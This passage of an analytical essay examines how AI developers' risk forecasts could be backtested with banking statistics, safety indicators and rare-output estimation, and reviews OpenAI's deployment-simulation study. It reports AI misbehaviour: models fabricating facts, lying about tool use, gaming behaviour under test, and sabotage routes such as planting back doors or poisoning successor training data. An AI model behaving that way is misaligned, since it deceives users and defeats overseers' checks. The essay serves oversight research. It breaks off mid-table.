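Somebody other than the developer should decide disputed cases. Under the Basel Committee's current standard, a bank can have an exception disregarded only if the loss came from a risk that its model could not adequately capture, the bank already held more capital against that risk than it lost that day, and the supervisor does not object. An AI version could excuse a developer for a harm only if the developer had declared in advance that it couldn't forecast that harm and had put a separate safeguard in place.

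### Testing with and without safeguards

Banks compare each forecast with the actual result and with a hypothetical result that assumes the day's starting positions stayed the same. The nearest AI equivalent of the hypothetical result comes from a model without safeguards, and the equivalent of the actual result comes from the model as shipped.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, argued that companies should report tests of their models both with and without safeguards, and found that most reported only one. Tests without safeguards show what could happen if someone gets round them or steals the model, while tests with them show whether the safeguards work. To illustrate the difference, the researchers asked four models chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger a refusal, then rewrote the questions as realistic requests for help with a chemical weapon.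 OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o had similar knowledge, answering 70% to 75% of the questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%.

In the cyber example, the rate forecast applies to the model as shipped, and the ceiling applies to the model without safeguards. Mixing them up would make the developer's forecast look more accurate than it was. If outside teams could use only the public version, its refusals might stop them from taking over the network, and the ceiling would appear to hold even though the developer had underestimated the model.

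A bank can calculate its hypothetical result every evening from market prices, but an AI developer can't observe public use of a version it never released. The developer therefore needs a second round of tests, preferably by outsiders with full access. If a model's weights can be downloaded, users can remove the safeguards themselves, so the result without safeguards is also an actual result.

### Scoring how wrong a forecast was

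A count of exceptions doesn't measure how far a rate exceeds its limit. With a limit of 12 per 100,000, a rate of 13 and a rate of 1,300 each count as one exception. The count also leaves out false alarms. A developer that set every limit at 1,000 per 100,000, and predicted that every model could take over a company's network, would never have an exception, but its forecasts would be useless.

Proper scoring rules deal with both problems. Under such a rule, a forecaster does best, on average, by stating true beliefs. The Brier score does this for events that either happen or don't:

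Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here n is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is q but reports p. Her expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). She can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when p equals q, so she gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she believes.

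Suppose developers set capability ceilings for ten models and outsiders break one of them. A forecaster who gave each ceiling a 10% chance of being broken scores 0.09. An alarmist who gave each a 100% chance scores 0.90, despite having no exceptions. Someone who gave each a 50% chance scores 0.25.

The Brier score is less useful for very rare events. If a catastrophe happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance scores 0.980 and one who gave it a 0.01% chance scores 0.9998, although the second was far more wrong. A logarithmic score separates them better. For rates, Williams and colleagues used a score of this type, the binomial negative log-likelihood (NLL):

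NLL = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)]

N is the number of replies graded, K is the number found harmful, and p is the forecast rate. The score measures how surprising the observed count is under the forecast, so a lower score is again better. In the cyber example, N is 500,000 and K is 75.

| Forecast rate per 100,000 | NLL | Distance from the best possible score |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 (half the observed rate) | 749.8 | 14.5 |
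| 8 (the developer's estimate) | 747.5 | 12.1 |
| 15 (the observed rate) | 735.4 | 0 |
| 30 (twice the observed rate) | 758.4 | 23.0 |
| 1,000 (the alarmist) | 5,369.8 | 4,634.4 |

The alarmist now does much worse than the developer. A forecast of exactly zero would do worst, because one harmful reply would make its score infinite. Williams and colleagues avoid this by adding half a case to the count before turning it into a forecast, so a simulation with no cases still produces a small positive rate.

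The table also shows that the score penalises a forecast of twice the observed rate more than a forecast of half that rate. This is a drawback because, as the governance researcher Alan Chan has pointed out, an underestimate is usually the worse mistake for safety. It would be better to keep the score unchanged and be cautious in the release decision, for example by requiring strong safeguards even when the forecast rate is low. A developer could then give its honest estimate without implying that the estimated rate is safe enough.

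A regulator could use both methods. Exceptions are easy to explain and penalize, and scores show whether a developer is avoiding exceptions by setting its limits too loosely.

### Forecasting the results of tests

All these forecasts can be checked only by waiting for events after release. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* (2024), Chan proposed a quicker check called a prediction evaluation, in which a developer forecasts the results of tests it hasn't run.

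In his main example, a developer needs a regulator's approval to release a model and submits its test results. The regulator then builds a new set of tests of the same general kind but with more varied inputs. It puts the developer's staff in a monitored setting where they can't run those tests, describes the tests in detail, and asks them to predict, yes or no, whether the model will succeed at each one. The regulator then compares their predictions with what the model does. If the staff do little better than chance, they probably don't understand how their results apply to new situations. The regulator could then ask for more testing, require closer monitoring or block the release.

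The difficulty is stopping the developer from running the tests and reporting the answers as predictions. Besides supervising the staff, the regulator could limit their time, computing power or knowledge of the tests. Chan warns against limits so strict that nobody could predict the results of even a well-understood model.

Yes-or-no answers also need a sensible standard. If the model fails 90% of the tests, someone who always answers "no" will be right 90% of the time, so the 50% accuracy that Chan mentions as chance performance would be too low a bar. Asking for probabilities and using a Brier score would help. So would another of Chan's suggestions, comparing the developer with a control group that knows only basic facts, such as the model's size and the computing power used to train it.

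That control group might be hard to beat. The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at the NeurIPS 2026 conference asked entrants for the probability that an AI system would answer each question on an unseen benchmark correctly, and graded them with Brier scores. Stanford AIMS Lab's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS 2026* describes the aim as helping organisations such as hospitals and schools judge AI systems with limited testing.

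*How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (Shan, Yang and Zhao, 2026) describes a competition entry that asks Claude Opus 5.5 to estimate a system's accuracy from its name, a few public facts and some sample questions. In trial runs on hidden benchmarks, before seeing any of the system's graded answers, the method scored 0.199, where lower is better and guessing 50% every time scores 0.250. On public benchmarks, its estimate was about as accurate as one based on four to eight of the system's own answers. A developer that predicts its test results well may therefore know little more than an informed outsider. For benchmarks released after Claude's training data ended, however, the method's estimates ranked systems hardly better than their release dates did. Such estimates would therefore probably be a weaker control group for new models facing new tests, the case that matters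 most for a release decision.

*Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) found that language models had trouble predicting exact benchmark scores but gave useful signals about which benchmarks would be harder. A regulator might therefore get better forecasts by asking which of two tests a model is more likely to fail than by asking for its exact scores.

Chan raises a good objection to his own proposal: a developer that is unsure about its results could just run more tests. If the model passes them all, it may not matter much that the developer failed to predict some of the results. That depends on whether the extra tests cover the situations users will create. They never cover all of them, so a developer's record of predicting unfamiliar results is still informative. But that record comes from laboratory tests, and a prediction evaluation mainly checks whether the developer knows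 how the model will act in a given situation. To forecast behaviour in use, the developer must also know what situations the model will meet.

### Indicators borrowed from self-driving cars

Makers of self-driving vehicles write a safety case and keep checking its claims after release. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The safety standard UL 4600 requires makers to attach safety performance indicators to the claims in that argument. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, and that the claim is false if the measurement crosses it. The claim may still be false if the measurement doesn't cross the threshold,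 because the indicator may have missed something.

Some indicators are lagging, such as the number of collisions. Others are leading, meant to give warning before anyone is hurt. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) gives the example of how often one sensor channel fails to detect a pedestrian. UL 4600 does not let a company rely on lagging indicators alone. It also strongly recommends comparing predictions from the leading indicators with later results from the lagging ones, and adjusting the leading indicators to fit, which amounts to a backtest.

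AI developers could do something similar, since researchers have already drafted safety cases for AI models. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) breaks the claim that a model lacks dangerous cyber abilities into smaller claims about how attackers might use it, which test tasks stand in for those attacks, and how well the model does on them. In the invented example, "the model cannot take over a company's network unaided" would be one such claim. A leading indicator could be the number of steps in such an attack that outside testers get the model to complete, and a lagging indicator could be the number of real attacks traced to the model.

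Prediction evaluations and safety indicators would catch different mistakes. A prediction evaluation can expose a developer's poor understanding before release, when holding the model back is still easy. Indicators rely on evidence from real use, which may arrive too late. Ratiu and colleagues acknowledge this problem for vehicles, where the response to a breach can range from lowering speeds to grounding the whole fleet.

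Indicators also treat a breach differently from the banking rule. One exception is weak evidence against a bank's model, but under UL 4600 one breach means that a claim in the safety case is false and the company must investigate. That is the better approach for a capability ceiling, because one success proves that the AI model has the ability. It would be a bad way to judge a forecast that gives an incident a 2% chance, because the incident could happen even if the forecast were right.

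Ratiu and colleagues also propose indicators for monitoring the other indicators. One of them tracks accidents that happened without any earlier warning from the lower-level measurements. An AI developer could similarly list every serious incident that happened without any of its published limits being exceeded first.

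## How many observations would a fair test need?

A bank gets about 250 backtesting results a year, which is often too few for its supervisor to tell a good model from a mediocre one. An AI developer makes only a handful of major releases a year. Making several forecasts for each release helps less than one might expect.

### Eighty forecasts from eight releases

Suppose a developer makes eight releases and publishes ten limits with each, claiming 95% confidence in every limit. If the claims are accurate, about four of these 80 forecasts will fail. Under the Basel Committee's method for other sample sizes, the amber zone starts at seven exceptions and the red zone at 13. If the 80 outcomes are independent, the developer's chances are as follows.

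| True exception rate | Green (0 to 6) | Amber (7 to 12) | Red (13 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, as claimed | 89.5% | 10.5% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 30.0% | 64.6% | 5.4% |
| 15% | 3.5% | 54.2% | 42.4% |

A developer whose limits fail twice as often as it claims still lands in the green zone 30% of the time. The banking rule is slightly less effective, since a bank with double the permitted exception rate stays green about 44% of the time. A test with 80 forecasts can work as well as one with 250 trading days because it allows a 5% chance of an exception per forecast, instead of 1% per day, so there are more exceptions to count.

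If the developer claimed 99% confidence instead, the amber zone would start at two exceptions. An accurate developer would then reach amber or worse 19% of the time, and one that has exceptions twice as often as it claimed would stay green 52% of the time. Both errors become more likely, so a developer that wants a fair test should publish limits that it expects to break now and then, even if 99% sounds more reassuring.

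A regulator would need roughly 230 independent forecasts to detect a doubled exception rate 90% of the time with a 5% false alarm rate. At ten forecasts per release, that would take about 23 releases.

### Forecasts about one model tend to fail together

These calculations depend heavily on the assumption of independence. A developer's testers will probably set several of a new model's limits too low at once if they misjudge how people will use it, or if it behaves better under test than in use.

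Statisticians adjust for correlated outcomes by dividing the number of observations by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of forecasts per release and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.3, the divisor is 3.7, so 80 forecasts carry about as much information as 22 independent ones. The 0.3 is only illustrative, and a regulator would need a record of many releases to estimate the real correlation.

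Publishing more limits per release doesn't solve the problem. With 100 limits for each of eight releases, the developer would have 800 forecasts, but they would provide only as much information as about 26 independent ones. Adding more limits could never raise that number above 27. The developer would do better to choose forecasts that are likely to fail for different reasons, such as a limit on flattery and a ceiling on hacking ability, which probably have less in common than two limits on flattery.

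Correlation also makes the zones unfair to accurate developers. Exceptions arrive in batches, so a developer whose claims are right will have more releases with no exceptions and more with many. Under the beta-binomial, a standard model of correlated failures, with ρ at 0.3, an accurate developer's chance of reaching amber or worse rises from 10.5% to about 22%, and its chance of reaching red rises from 0.02% to about 3%. A regulator that ignored the correlation would wrongly treat red as near-proof of bad forecasting.

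### Testing the number of exceptions and their timing

Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, proposed a formal test of the exception rate. It compares how well two rates explain the count: the rate the forecaster claimed and the rate that occurred. With x exceptions in n forecasts and a claimed rate of p, the statistic is

LR = 2 × [x ln(x/(np)) + (n − x) ln((n − x)/(n(1 − p)))]

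If the claim is right and the sample is large, LR exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. In the example, n is 80 and p is 0.05. Eight exceptions, double the expected number, give an LR of 3.3, so the developer passes. With nine, LR is 4.9 and the developer fails. It also fails with no exceptions, because LR is then 8.2. This is useful because 80 forecasts without an exception suggest that the developer set its limits too loosely.

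Kupiec's test uses only the total number of exceptions, so it can't distinguish five spread over a year from five in one week. Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating interval forecasts*, objected that most of the literature tested only whether the overall rate was right. His test adds a second statistic, which measures whether an exception today makes one tomorrow more likely. Suppose two banks each have five exceptions in 250 days. Both pass Kupiec's test, with a likelihood ratio of 2.0. On the second statistic, the bank scores about 0.2 if its exceptions are isolated and about 31 if they fall on consecutive days, which is above the cut-off of 3.84.

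Christoffersen's test has very little data to use when applied to AI releases. Ten limits on one model have no natural order, so "today" and "tomorrow" have to mean one release and the next, and eight releases provide only seven such pairs. A regulator could more usefully check whether the exceptions cluster in particular releases. Eight exceptions from one model suggest a problem with that model's evaluation, but if they are spread evenly across eight models, the pattern suggests that the developer habitually sets its limits a little low.

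Even with a full year of bank data, Kupiec's test and Christoffersen's combined test often fail to reject wrong models. Lopez (1998), in *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates*, ran both tests on seven wrong models of a simulated portfolio whose true risk he knew, using 250 days of results and 1,000 simulations. Kupiec's test rejected historical simulation, which many banks use, 23% of the time, and Christoffersen's rejected it 33% of the time. For a model that tracked volatility slightly differently from the truth, the rates were 5.1% and 6.7%, barely above the 5% false alarm rate. That model's forecasts were close to the true ones, so failing to reject it is less serious than failing to reject historical simulation. Christoffersen and Pelletier (2003) also described the power of such tests as relatively small in realistic samples.

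Lopez got a little more information from the same 250 days by scoring the size of each exception as well as counting it. Historical simulation then scored worse than the true model in 52% of simulations, compared with 38% when he only counted exceptions. AI developers can also score the size of a miss when they predict rates, where it is easy to measure, but not when they predict a yes-or-no event that has never happened.

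### When nothing has happened yet

Developers worry most about catastrophes, and for these the record so far is a row of zeros. If each release carries the same risk p of a catastrophe, the chance of n releases without one is (1 − p)^n. The highest risk that the record still allows, at 95% confidence, is the p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Releases without an event | Highest risk per release still compatible, at 95% confidence |
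|---|---|
| 8 | 31.2% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Twenty clean releases don't rule out a risk of nearly 14% per release. To show from its record alone that the risk is at most 1% per release, a developer would need 299 clean releases, which would take about 37 years at eight a year. By then, the early models would be too different from the current ones to be good evidence about them.

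The 13.9% figure is an upper bound, not an estimate of the risk. Without other evidence, the clean record can't rule out a risk just below that bound. People may have excellent reasons for thinking the risk is far lower, such as the model's inability to do basic steps of the dangerous task, but their conclusion would then rest on those reasons rather than on the clean record.

Experience can hardly ever confirm a very low risk estimate, but a single catastrophe can quickly discredit one. If a developer claims a risk of 1 in 10,000 per release and a catastrophe happens within 20 releases, the claim gave that outcome a chance of only 0.2%. This evidence comes only after the harm that everyone was trying to avoid.

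METR's reviewers would have been less confident in their assessment of Claude Opus 4.6's sabotage risk without weeks of public deployment free of "major incidents or dramatic new capability demonstrations", according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). How much should those weeks have raised their confidence?

By the same formula, five weeks without an incident are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a risk of up to 45% per week. A reviewer might also start by thinking there is a 5% chance that the model is dangerous. If "dangerous" means a 2% chance of a major incident each week and "safe" means 0.1%, her estimate should fall only to 4.6% after five quiet weeks. If "dangerous" means a 50% chance each week, it should fall to about 0.2%. Five quiet weeks are therefore good evidence against a model that would cause a major incident almost immediately, but very weak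 evidence against one that would do so rarely.

The absence of visible incidents is even weaker evidence about sabotage. METR's list of the ways Anthropic thought sabotage might happen includes planting back doors in code to benefit later models, poisoning those models' training data, and quietly doing bad work on safety research. Any of these could happen without causing a visible incident within weeks. The absence of surprising capability demonstrations is probably better evidence, because many users try hard to get impressive results from a new model and quickly publicise them.

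METR's reviewers said only that the quiet weeks raised their confidence. They also complained that there were relatively few falsifiable predictions about which long tasks the model could complete, and noted that Anthropic never gave even a rough idea of how much misbehaviour would be incompatible with its claims. Such predictions could have failed within weeks, so their success would have been stronger evidence than the absence of a catastrophe.

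### Borrowing observations from elsewhere

Combining several developers' records gives a larger sample. Five developers with eight clean releases each have 40 between them, which lowers the bound from 31.2% to 7.2%. This assumes that all 40 releases carry the same risk. If they don't, the bound applies to something like the industry average, and competitors' good records can hide a careless developer's higher risk. The developers also copy one another's training methods, so their releases aren't independent.

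Banks have a similar problem with borrowers who almost never default, such as governments and other banks. Pluto and Tasche (2005), in *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*, show that a bank can still do some pooling if it assumes only that it has ranked its borrowers correctly by risk, even if they are not all equally risky.

In their example, a bank has 100 borrowers in its safest grade, A, 400 in grade B and 300 in the riskiest grade, C, and none of them defaults during the year. Since A is no riskier than B or C, the most pessimistic possibility for A is that all three grades are equally risky. The bank can therefore use all 800 borrowers to calculate an upper bound on A's default probability, which is 0.37% at 95% confidence. The 100 A borrowers alone would have given 2.95%. The bound for B is 0.43%, based on the 700 borrowers in B and C, and the bound for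 C is 0.99%, based only on the 300 in C.

Applied to AI, the method would rank models from least to most dangerous and give useful bounds for small, older ones. It would be least useful for the newest and most capable model, the one a regulator most wants to know about. That model would usually be the riskiest, so, as with grade C, data on the others would not tighten its bound. The method would also fail if the ranking were wrong, and a less capable model with poor safeguards could easily be more dangerous than a stronger one.

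Pooling can raise a bound as well as lower it. When Pluto and Tasche supposed two defaults in B and one in C, the bound for A rose from 0.37% to 0.97%, though no A borrower had defaulted. Correlation also matters. With no defaults, the 95% bound for C rises from 0.99% to 2.78% if borrowers' risks are correlated as Basel rules assume.

The bound also depends on the chosen confidence level. In the original example, the bound for A runs from 0.09% at 50% confidence to 0.86% at 99.9%, and banks and supervisors argue about which level to use. Tasche (2011), in *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios*, proposed avoiding that choice by starting from a prior that treats every default rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then updating on the record. For 20 independent clean releases, this gives an estimated risk of 1 in 22, or 4.5%. But the same prior implies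 a 50% chance of catastrophe at the first release, before there is any evidence. The method still requires a choice of prior, which largely determines the answer when there is so little data.

Near misses are another source of observations. A developer could count attacks that its safeguards stopped at the last step, or break-ins that did limited damage, like those in Anthropic's exercises. METR's reviewers reasoned this way when they took the minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed as a sign that it might also have missed something worse. Near misses are more common than disasters and easier to learn from, but estimating the probability of disaster from them requires knowing how often they become catastrophes, say one in every thousand. Nobody can estimate that ratio from a record with no catastrophes. The count also depends on how hard the developer looks, so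 a rise may only reflect better monitoring.

### Checking after every release

A regulator will want to check the results after each release rather than wait for 23. With an ordinary 5% test, this is a mistake, because every check gives an accurate developer another chance to fail through bad luck, and its total chance of failing rises well above 5%.

Tests based on e-values avoid the problem, and they are easiest to understand as a series of bets. Suppose a regulator starts with an imaginary $1 and bets against each of the developer's 95% limits. If the limit fails, the regulator's money doubles. If it holds, the money shrinks to 94.7% of what it was. When the developer's claim is accurate, the regulator breaks even on average, since 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 is 1. Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of the money ever reaching $20 is at most 5%, however often the regulator checks.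 If it reaches $20, the regulator has good grounds for rejecting the claim.

With eight exceptions in 80 forecasts, the regulator would have $5.22, which is suggestive but short of the $20 it needs. If the true exception rate were 10%, the regulator would need roughly 150 independent forecasts on average to get there. It could stop as soon as it reached $20, so a developer with a much higher exception rate would fail sooner.

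Banks' forecasts suit this method well. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), a textbook, explains that the test stays valid even when outcomes depend on one another, because it judges each forecast given everything known when the bank made it. AI forecasts are less convenient because a developer publishes ten limits at once, before seeing any of the results, so the regulator can't treat them as ten successive bets. It can instead split its money equally among the ten, which keeps the betting fair however correlated the results are, but this is slow. With the same odds and one exception in every release, the regulator would need 59 releases to reach $20. Bolder bets would get there faster, but the regulator would risk losing most of its money during a run of good releases.

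Recent work has concentrated on expected shortfall, the average size of the worst losses. Oestmann and Dickhaus (2026), in *On E-Backtesting*, derive approximate minimum sample sizes for detecting when a bank understates it. They had to assume that the bank's VaR was correct and that only its estimate of losses beyond VaR was too low. Wang and Yu (2026), in *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models*, do not need a VaR forecast, but one of their two methods requires independent losses from an unchanging distribution and the other assumes a particular model of volatility. AI developers have no agreed model of how misbehaviour varies over time, so the simple betting test on exceptions seems the better starting point for them.

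### Estimating outputs too rare to observe

For some harms, the developer can get a much larger sample by studying a model's individual replies instead of whole releases. But the worst replies may be too rare to appear in testing. If people send a model a million queries a day and one reply in a million is harmful, testers who try 10,000 queries will probably see no harmful replies, while the public will see about one a day. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that OpenAI's deployment simulation also loses resolution when a behaviour is rare enough.

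*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from replies that testers can see to ones they can't. A model can answer the same query differently each time. A query that it usually refuses may get a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, and this rate is the query's elicitation probability. The researchers measure it for each query in a test set, take the ten highest values, and project how much higher the highest value would be in a much larger set.

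The projection relies on a pattern predicted by extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums. If p is the highest elicitation probability among n queries, then −ln p tends to shrink by the same proportion every time n grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a p of 1 in a million, and the worst of 1,000 has a p of 1 in 10,000. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Two more tenfold increases in n should bring it down to 4.1, so a developer who had not seen a single dangerous answer could forecast that the worst of 100,000 queries would have a p of about 1.7%.

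Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, mostly using queries for instructions on making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their settings for this kind of forecast, the figure was 72%. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a forecast that close is much better than reporting zero. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on the whole distribution.

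The main assumption is that the test queries come from the same population as the queries in use. Jones and colleagues say that they did not study what happens when this assumption fails, and that attackers may adapt their queries to the model. The forecasts also covered at most about 1,000 times as many queries as the tests, while real use can involve billions. For most of the misuse tests, they measured the probability of a specific dangerous sentence or keyword, because estimating the probability of any dangerous answer took too much computing.

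Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) try to close that last gap in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They make a deliberately unsafe version of a model by altering its internal activity, sample replies from it, and weight the harmful ones to correct for the alteration. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful reply, that reply gets a weight of one thousandth. The average of these weights estimates how often the original would give a harmful reply. With 500 samples, the researchers could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no harmful reply.

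They also showed that a single try can mislead. The open model Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 dangerous queries when they took its single most likely reply, but to 74% at least once when they sampled 10,000 replies per query. Small changes of wording mattered even more. Phi-4 had about a one in a million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, and a 19% chance when the question was rephrased. An accurate estimate for one query may therefore be badly wrong for the next, though Angell and colleagues could predict the worst risk among unseen rephrasings from a sample of similar ones.

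The method needs access to the model's weights, which a developer has and an outside tester usually lacks. Errors by the automated judge that labels replies as harmful also carry over into the results. The tests used small models that gave single replies without a separate reasoning stage, which is very different from an agent working for hours.

Eshra and colleagues estimate the chance of an extreme behaviour in stages, using only prompts and replies. If 10% of prompts produce a long reply, 10% of those produce a very long one, and 10% of those produce an extremely long one, the chance of the last is 1 in 1,000, but the tester never has to estimate anything rarer than 1 in 10. They got estimates with as few as 200 queries, including for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But they generated their prompts artificially and warn against reading the results as estimates of how common a behaviour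 is in real use. The behaviours they studied, excessive length and repetition, are also costly rather than dangerous.

All of this can improve a rate forecast, but it helps much less with an incident forecast, because a catastrophe rarely results from one bad reply alone. Someone has to act on the reply, or the model has to take a long series of steps without anyone stopping it.

### When the sample is too large

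When misbehaviour is common and grading is automated, a developer can have the opposite problem of too much data. No forecast is exactly right, so with enough data every developer fails. Suppose a developer forecasts 10 harmful replies per 100,000 and the observed rate is 10.5. A sample of one million replies would contain 105 harmful ones where the forecast implied 100, and Kupiec's statistic would be 0.2, well below the cut-off of 3.84. A sample of 100 million would contain 10,500 instead of 10,000, and the statistic would be 24.6. The developer would then fail for an error of 5%, which no sensible regulator would care about.

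The regulator should therefore set a tolerance in advance and test whether the error exceeds it. If the regulator allowed a true rate up to 50% above the forecast, the developer in this example would pass with either sample. In the sample of one million, the regulator would need about 170 harmful replies, not just more than 150, to be confident that the true rate exceeded that limit.

Choosing the tolerance takes judgement, because statistics can't determine it. A reasonable choice is the smallest error that would have changed the release decision, which depends on the harm. A rate 50% higher than predicted may be acceptable for replies that flatter the user but not for replies that help someone make a weapon.

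## How well have tests forecast everyday misbehaviour after release?

OpenAI has run the closest thing so far to a true backtest of an AI evaluation. Before looking at how its GPT-5.4 Thinking model was behaving in ChatGPT, Williams and colleagues forecast how often it would commit each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, then measured the actual rates. Three quarters of the forecasts were within a factor of two of the actual rate. But assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like the previous model would have been about as accurate.

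### How deployment simulation works

Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 about a tax form, got an answer and asked a follow-up question. The researchers keep the conversation through the follow-up question, discard GPT-5.2's next reply, and have GPT-5.4 write one instead. They do this for a random sample of real conversations with identifying details removed, so requests appear in roughly the same proportions as in real use. An automated grader then checks whether each new reply falls into any of the 20 categories. If it flags 20 replies out of 200,000, the forecast is 10 per 100,000.

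The simulation covers only one reply per conversation. The researchers tried simulating several turns in early experiments, but this didn't noticeably improve the estimates. A separate automated audit searches the simulated replies for misbehaviour outside the existing categories, so that the researchers can add it. After release, they run the same graders on real conversations with the new model.

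Eleven of the categories cover content that OpenAI forbids, such as harassment, sexual content, praise for extremism, help with violent crime, and replies that reinforce a user's delusions or encourage emotional dependence. Eight cover misaligned behaviour, most of it dishonest. The model might invent a tool's output, for example, or falsely tell the user that it is working in the background. The remaining category, evaluation awareness, counts replies where the model mentions in its written reasoning that it is being tested.

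All of these misbehaviours are uncommon. The most frequent in GPT-5.4 was "fabricated facts", where the model presents something as true although its own reasoning indicates otherwise. This occurred in about 322 of every 100,000 replies, while extremist content occurred in fewer than 5.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million real conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the researchers applied the method in retrospect, which is weaker evidence because people who already know the outcomes can unintentionally tune a method to fit them.

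### Two simpler forecasts to beat

Even a fairly accurate forecast is useless if a method that takes less work would have been just as accurate. Williams and colleagues compared their forecasting method with two others.

One forecast came from OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, which are real requests that earlier models handled badly. According to *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI uses these tests in its launch decisions. The scores don't measure how often a model misbehaves in real use. GPT-5.4 failed 21% of the challenging harassment prompts, but its rate of harassment in real replies was 0.06%. For each category, the researchers fitted a line between the logarithms of the three earlier models' test scores and real rates, then used it to forecast GPT-5.4's real rate. Three points are very few for fitting a line, and only nine categories had suitable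 prompts.

The other forecast was that the new model would have the same real rate as the previous one. For example, GPT-5.2 produced harassment in 56.0 of every 100,000 replies, so the forecast for GPT-5.4 was also 56.0. This forecast doesn't require testing the new model. If a test's forecast isn't more accurate, the developer could have learned as much about the new model's rates from the old model's.

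### Which way the rates moved

Simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. Over three releases, there were 13 cases in which a category's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and both methods could make a prediction. Simulation got the direction right in 12 of these cases, and Challenging Prompts did in 7. Simulation was wrong only about sexual content in GPT-5.2, where it predicted a decrease but the rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000.

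The 12 to 7 result is less decisive than it looks, because three of the five cases where the methods differed concerned extremism. Every model passed all the challenging prompts on extremism, so that test predicted no change. Without those three cases, Challenging Prompts was right in 7 out of 10 and the other method in 9. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, Challenging Prompts did slightly better, with 9 right against 8.

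Only four of the 13 cases came from the blind forecast for GPT-5.4. Simulation got all four right, and Challenging Prompts got two right. In a forum post, Williams and colleagues attribute the 92% success rate (12 out of 13) to "our GPT-5.4 study", but most of the 13 cases were retrospective.

### How close the forecasts were

The forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale, across 20 categories and three models. Some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that gets these differences roughly right will have a high correlation. The rates that Williams and colleagues published for GPT-5.4 alone give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation forecast and 0.87 for a forecast that reuses the previous model's rates. The median error is also about the same for both, a factor of roughly 1.5.

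The researchers preregistered the hypothesis that simulation would forecast better than the previous rate, judged by average negative log-likelihood. Simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average, with a p-value of 0.66. If neither method were better, a result at least this favourable to simulation would occur about two thirds of the time.

A few common categories largely determine that average. Compared with using the old rate as the forecast, simulation did worst on fabricated facts, where it forecast 127 per 100,000, the old rate was 268 and the real rate was 322. It did best on lying about tools, where it forecast 198, the old rate was 65 and the real rate was 207. These two differences nearly cancel out, and most of simulation's remaining shortfall comes from calculator hacking.

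In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do a sum but behaves as though it had searched for something. This appeared with GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new misbehaviour that OpenAI knows of in ChatGPT over this period. The researchers' audit later found the behaviour in a simulated release of GPT-5.1, so OpenAI could have caught it before the real one. But for GPT-5.4, simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The old rate of 11.0 was much closer. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and live environments, and acknowledge that such errors "limit the reliance one can place on our pipeline".

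Simulation does look better where rates changed. It was closer than the old rate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but in only three of the nine that changed less. OpenAI's announcement compares simulation with the old rate only for the categories that changed, which OpenAI considers the most important for assessing a release.

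The categories whose rates change matter most, but nobody knows before release which ones they will be. Comparing forecasts on only those categories is also biased against the previous-rate forecast, which assumes no change and is therefore wrong on all of them. A developer who sees a simulated rise still has to decide whether it is real or an artefact, and the full set of 20 categories is a better guide to that.

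### Five exceptions each

Williams and colleagues forecast rates, not limits, so a count of exceptions requires somebody to choose a limit. If the limit is twice the forecast, simulation has five exceptions and so does the previous rate. Seven categories are involved (rates per 100,000 replies):

| Category | Previous rate (GPT-5.2) | Simulation forecast | Real rate (GPT-5.4) | Exception for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
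| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | Both |
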